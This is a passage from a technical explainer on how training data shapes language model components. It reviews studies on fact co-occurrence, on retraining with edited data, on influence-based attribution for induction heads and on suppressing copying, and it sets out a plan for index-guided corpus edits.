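Elazar and colleagues applied the formula to BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. They tested whether a model names the object that appears most often with a subject, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In some prompts, such as "Paris is not the capital of", the usual answer is wrong. When an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject, this raised BERT-base's chance of predicting it by 18.5 percentage points. The average increase across 25 versions trained with different random seeds was 17.8 points. For a model that always gave the correct answer, the increase would have been 0.2 points.

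Elazar and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model on the same text, and the effect was only 5.8 points. The same counts can evidently have different effects depending on how a model is trained.

The method assumes that the researcher has measured everything that affects both the count and the outcome, and nobody can verify this. Like matching on model confidence, adjusting for variety may remove part of the real effect, because phrases that occur more often usually end up in more contexts.

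### Editing a stretch of training

A researcher who has a saved checkpoint and the training text that came next can edit that text and repeat that part of training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 in *Rewriting History*. They chose facts that the model had just learned, used WIMBD's search command to find documents in the preceding stretch of training data that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, and replaced those documents with unrelated ones. This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents.

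Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always guessing the most common answer, while accuracy on other facts barely moved. Only replacing every document that mentioned either name, which changed 17–44% of the text, lowered accuracy to the level of guessing. Moving documents with both names earlier in training made the model learn some facts sooner.

So co-occurrence contributes to learning, but the latest co-occurrences aren't the whole cause. The model may have built on what it learned from earlier batches, or connected the two names through other documents. The larger edit is harder to interpret because it also changes topics and word frequencies.

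Nadkarni and colleagues also found that repeating the same training on the same data gave different results, which they attribute to how the work is split across processors. On multiple-choice questions that the original model had just learned, the repeated runs got only 78–90% right. A single run on edited data could therefore show a drop that the edit did not cause.

They measured only the models' answers. A researcher could use the same checkpoints to directly test the correlation between co-occurrence and linear maps by fitting the maps before and after the edit. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) comes closer to this by following the circuits for newly added facts through continued pretraining.

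Another way to save money is to put several experiments into one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted paraphrases of four texts while training a 1B OLMo 2 model, and adjusted the number of paraphrases according to how well the model was learning. Each text needed roughly 0.003% of the training data. This figure is a useful estimate of the amount required, but the results are a poor basis for correlating knowledge with exposure, because the model's knowledge determined its exposure.

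### Finding the text that builds a head

All these edits begin with a guess about which text matters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead uses influence functions to score every training sample for its effect on one attention head:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's error on sample z, ∇f is the gradient of f, a score for how well the head does its job, and H describes the curvature of the error. For an induction head, f measures how much the head's output promotes the correct token in repeated random sequences. The gradients cover only the head's weights, which keeps the calculation manageable.

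Suppose the head has a single weight. Raising it by one unit improves copying by 3 and lowers the error on the sample by 2. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −(−2 × 3)/4 = 1.5. The influence is positive because training on this sample pushes the weight in the direction that improves copying.

The researchers tested the scores by retraining Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from the 1,000 steps in which its main induction head formed, and picked the 100,000 with the highest scores. In one run, they ignored the gradients from these samples, which delayed or weakened the head. In another, they inserted extra copies of them shortly before the head would normally form, and it formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random samples made little difference. They got similar results for previous-token heads.

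However, the edited models eventually reached similar scores. The head's score rose even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. The chosen samples therefore affected when the head formed, but no small set of texts was essential to it.

Many of the top samples look like junk. One is an XML settings file that defines a series of colours in long, nearly identical blocks of characters, and another repeats "Aczg". Others are LaTeX and computer code. To test whether the structure mattered more than the content, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns and write programs that generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10–16% in all four models.

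An induction head learns from strings that repeat within one training sequence, but a string's total count doesn't distinguish such repeats from single occurrences in many documents. Dividing the total count by the number of documents that contain the string gives a rough measure of repetition, although a long document may span several sequences.

Even repetition counts may be too crude. In one control, the researchers added samples that matched the influential ones on bigrams, trigrams, topic area and entropy (how unpredictable the text is), but these had a weaker effect than the influential samples. They conclude that the influence scores capture more than repeated n-grams. The paper describes the matching only briefly, so it is unclear whether the matched samples had as many repeats, at similar distances, as the influential ones.

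The scores also miss indirect effects, such as text that helps an induction head by first improving a previous-token head. Measuring only one head can also make it seem that an intervention destroyed a mechanism that had only moved to other heads. In the 160M model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads became stronger.

### Preventing induction heads

Stronger interventions can nearly stop induction heads from forming. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how each token in the training text affects each head of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. One group of tokens, mostly those that complete a repeated phrase, was closely tied to the induction circuit. They then trained new models in which these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual. Induction heads almost never formed when the tokens counted for nothing. One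 or two formed at the normal weight, and often three formed at four times that weight.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using a 1B model trained on the Pile. Whenever a bigram had already occurred in the same sequence, they ignored the model's error on the bigram's second token, which affected 31.7% of tokens. They left the text unchanged, so the model could still use those tokens as context.

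| Measurement | Normal training | Repeats ignored | Random tokens ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% | 93.5% |
| Heads that ever scored above 80% for induction-style attention | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 | – |

The last column makes the experiment convincing because it rules out the loss of nearly a third of the training signal as the explanation.

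How much repetition does a head need? Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small models on artificial text with natural bigram statistics. They varied two properties. Frequency is how often a token A comes up again after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B then follows it. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

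0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.01, the required reliability is 0.89. Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when frequency was 0.9 and reliability was 0.1. Both settings produce the same number of repeated bigrams, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, so anyone counting only completed repeats would have predicted the same result for both.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

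Researchers have long suspected that induction heads underlie in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the prompt. To test this, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* measured in-context learning by comparing the model's error at the 500th token of a text with its average error over the first 50 tokens. Removing the influential samples weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning by this measure, and adding them strengthened both. The paper calls this direct causal evidence but allows that other factors may play a part.

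The experiment shows that the same data affects both, but the data could have improved in-context learning through other components. The measure of in-context learning is also a problem. Şahin and colleagues found that a nearly identical measure mostly reflects copying, and that normal training produced no sudden improvement when they left out tokens the model could copy.

They also tested 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. The model with few induction heads averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal one. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the model with few induction heads scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. These scores are low, and the main results come from one run per condition, but they are still good evidence that some in-context learning can develop with very little copying, and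 the link in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is probably specific to copying.

### Planning an edit with an index

Let's return to the MLP block that supposedly stores "copper wire". An index is useful at nearly every stage of a causal test.

1. **Choose the stretch of training.** If the phrase has 10,000 copies in Pythia's training data, about 70 fall in any 1,000 steps. Editing those 70 tests whether recent exposure strengthens the block's response. To test whether the response would ever have formed, the researcher has to edit every copy from the start.
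2. **Select the passages and keep other counts constant.** Deleting "copper wire" also makes "wire" rarer. It is better to change some copies of "copper wire" to "copper roof" and the same number of "tin roof" to "tin wire". All four words then occur as often as before, and only the pairings change.
3. **Search the edited text.** A public index covers only the original corpus, so this needs a new one. For 1,000 steps, it would take about 15 GB at seven bytes per token. Repeating the search that selected the passages will return zero even if it missed half of them, so the check should use a different method, such as a character-level search that ignores capitals and line breaks.
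4. **Find matched controls.** These are pairs with similar counts, document frequencies and sources. The researcher leaves some alone and makes equally awkward swaps in others, to control for how well the words fit.
5. Train several copies with and without the edit, and measure the block's contribution to all the pairs.

An exact search would miss "wire made of copper", "copper cable" and any translations. For facts, it would miss passages that refer to someone only by a nickname or a pronoun. Gottesman and colleagues report that searching by entity label outperforms existing tools by as much as 80.4%, so many such passages could remain in the training data.

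The exact rule in Şahin and colleagues' experiment treats "National" with and without a leading space as different tokens, although the model represents the two similarly. When the researchers also ignored repeats made of similar tokens, the fall in copying accuracy by the end of training grew from 66% to 89%. Part of the extra fall may be due to the model having less to learn from, since the broader rule removed 52.5% of the training signal and the random control matched only the exact rule.

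If a component remains after an edit that covers only exact matches, the researcher can repeat the experiment with an edit that also covers paraphrases and related terms. A further drop in the component's strength would suggest that this additional text was helping to maintain it, provided that removing the same amount of unrelated text has no such effect.
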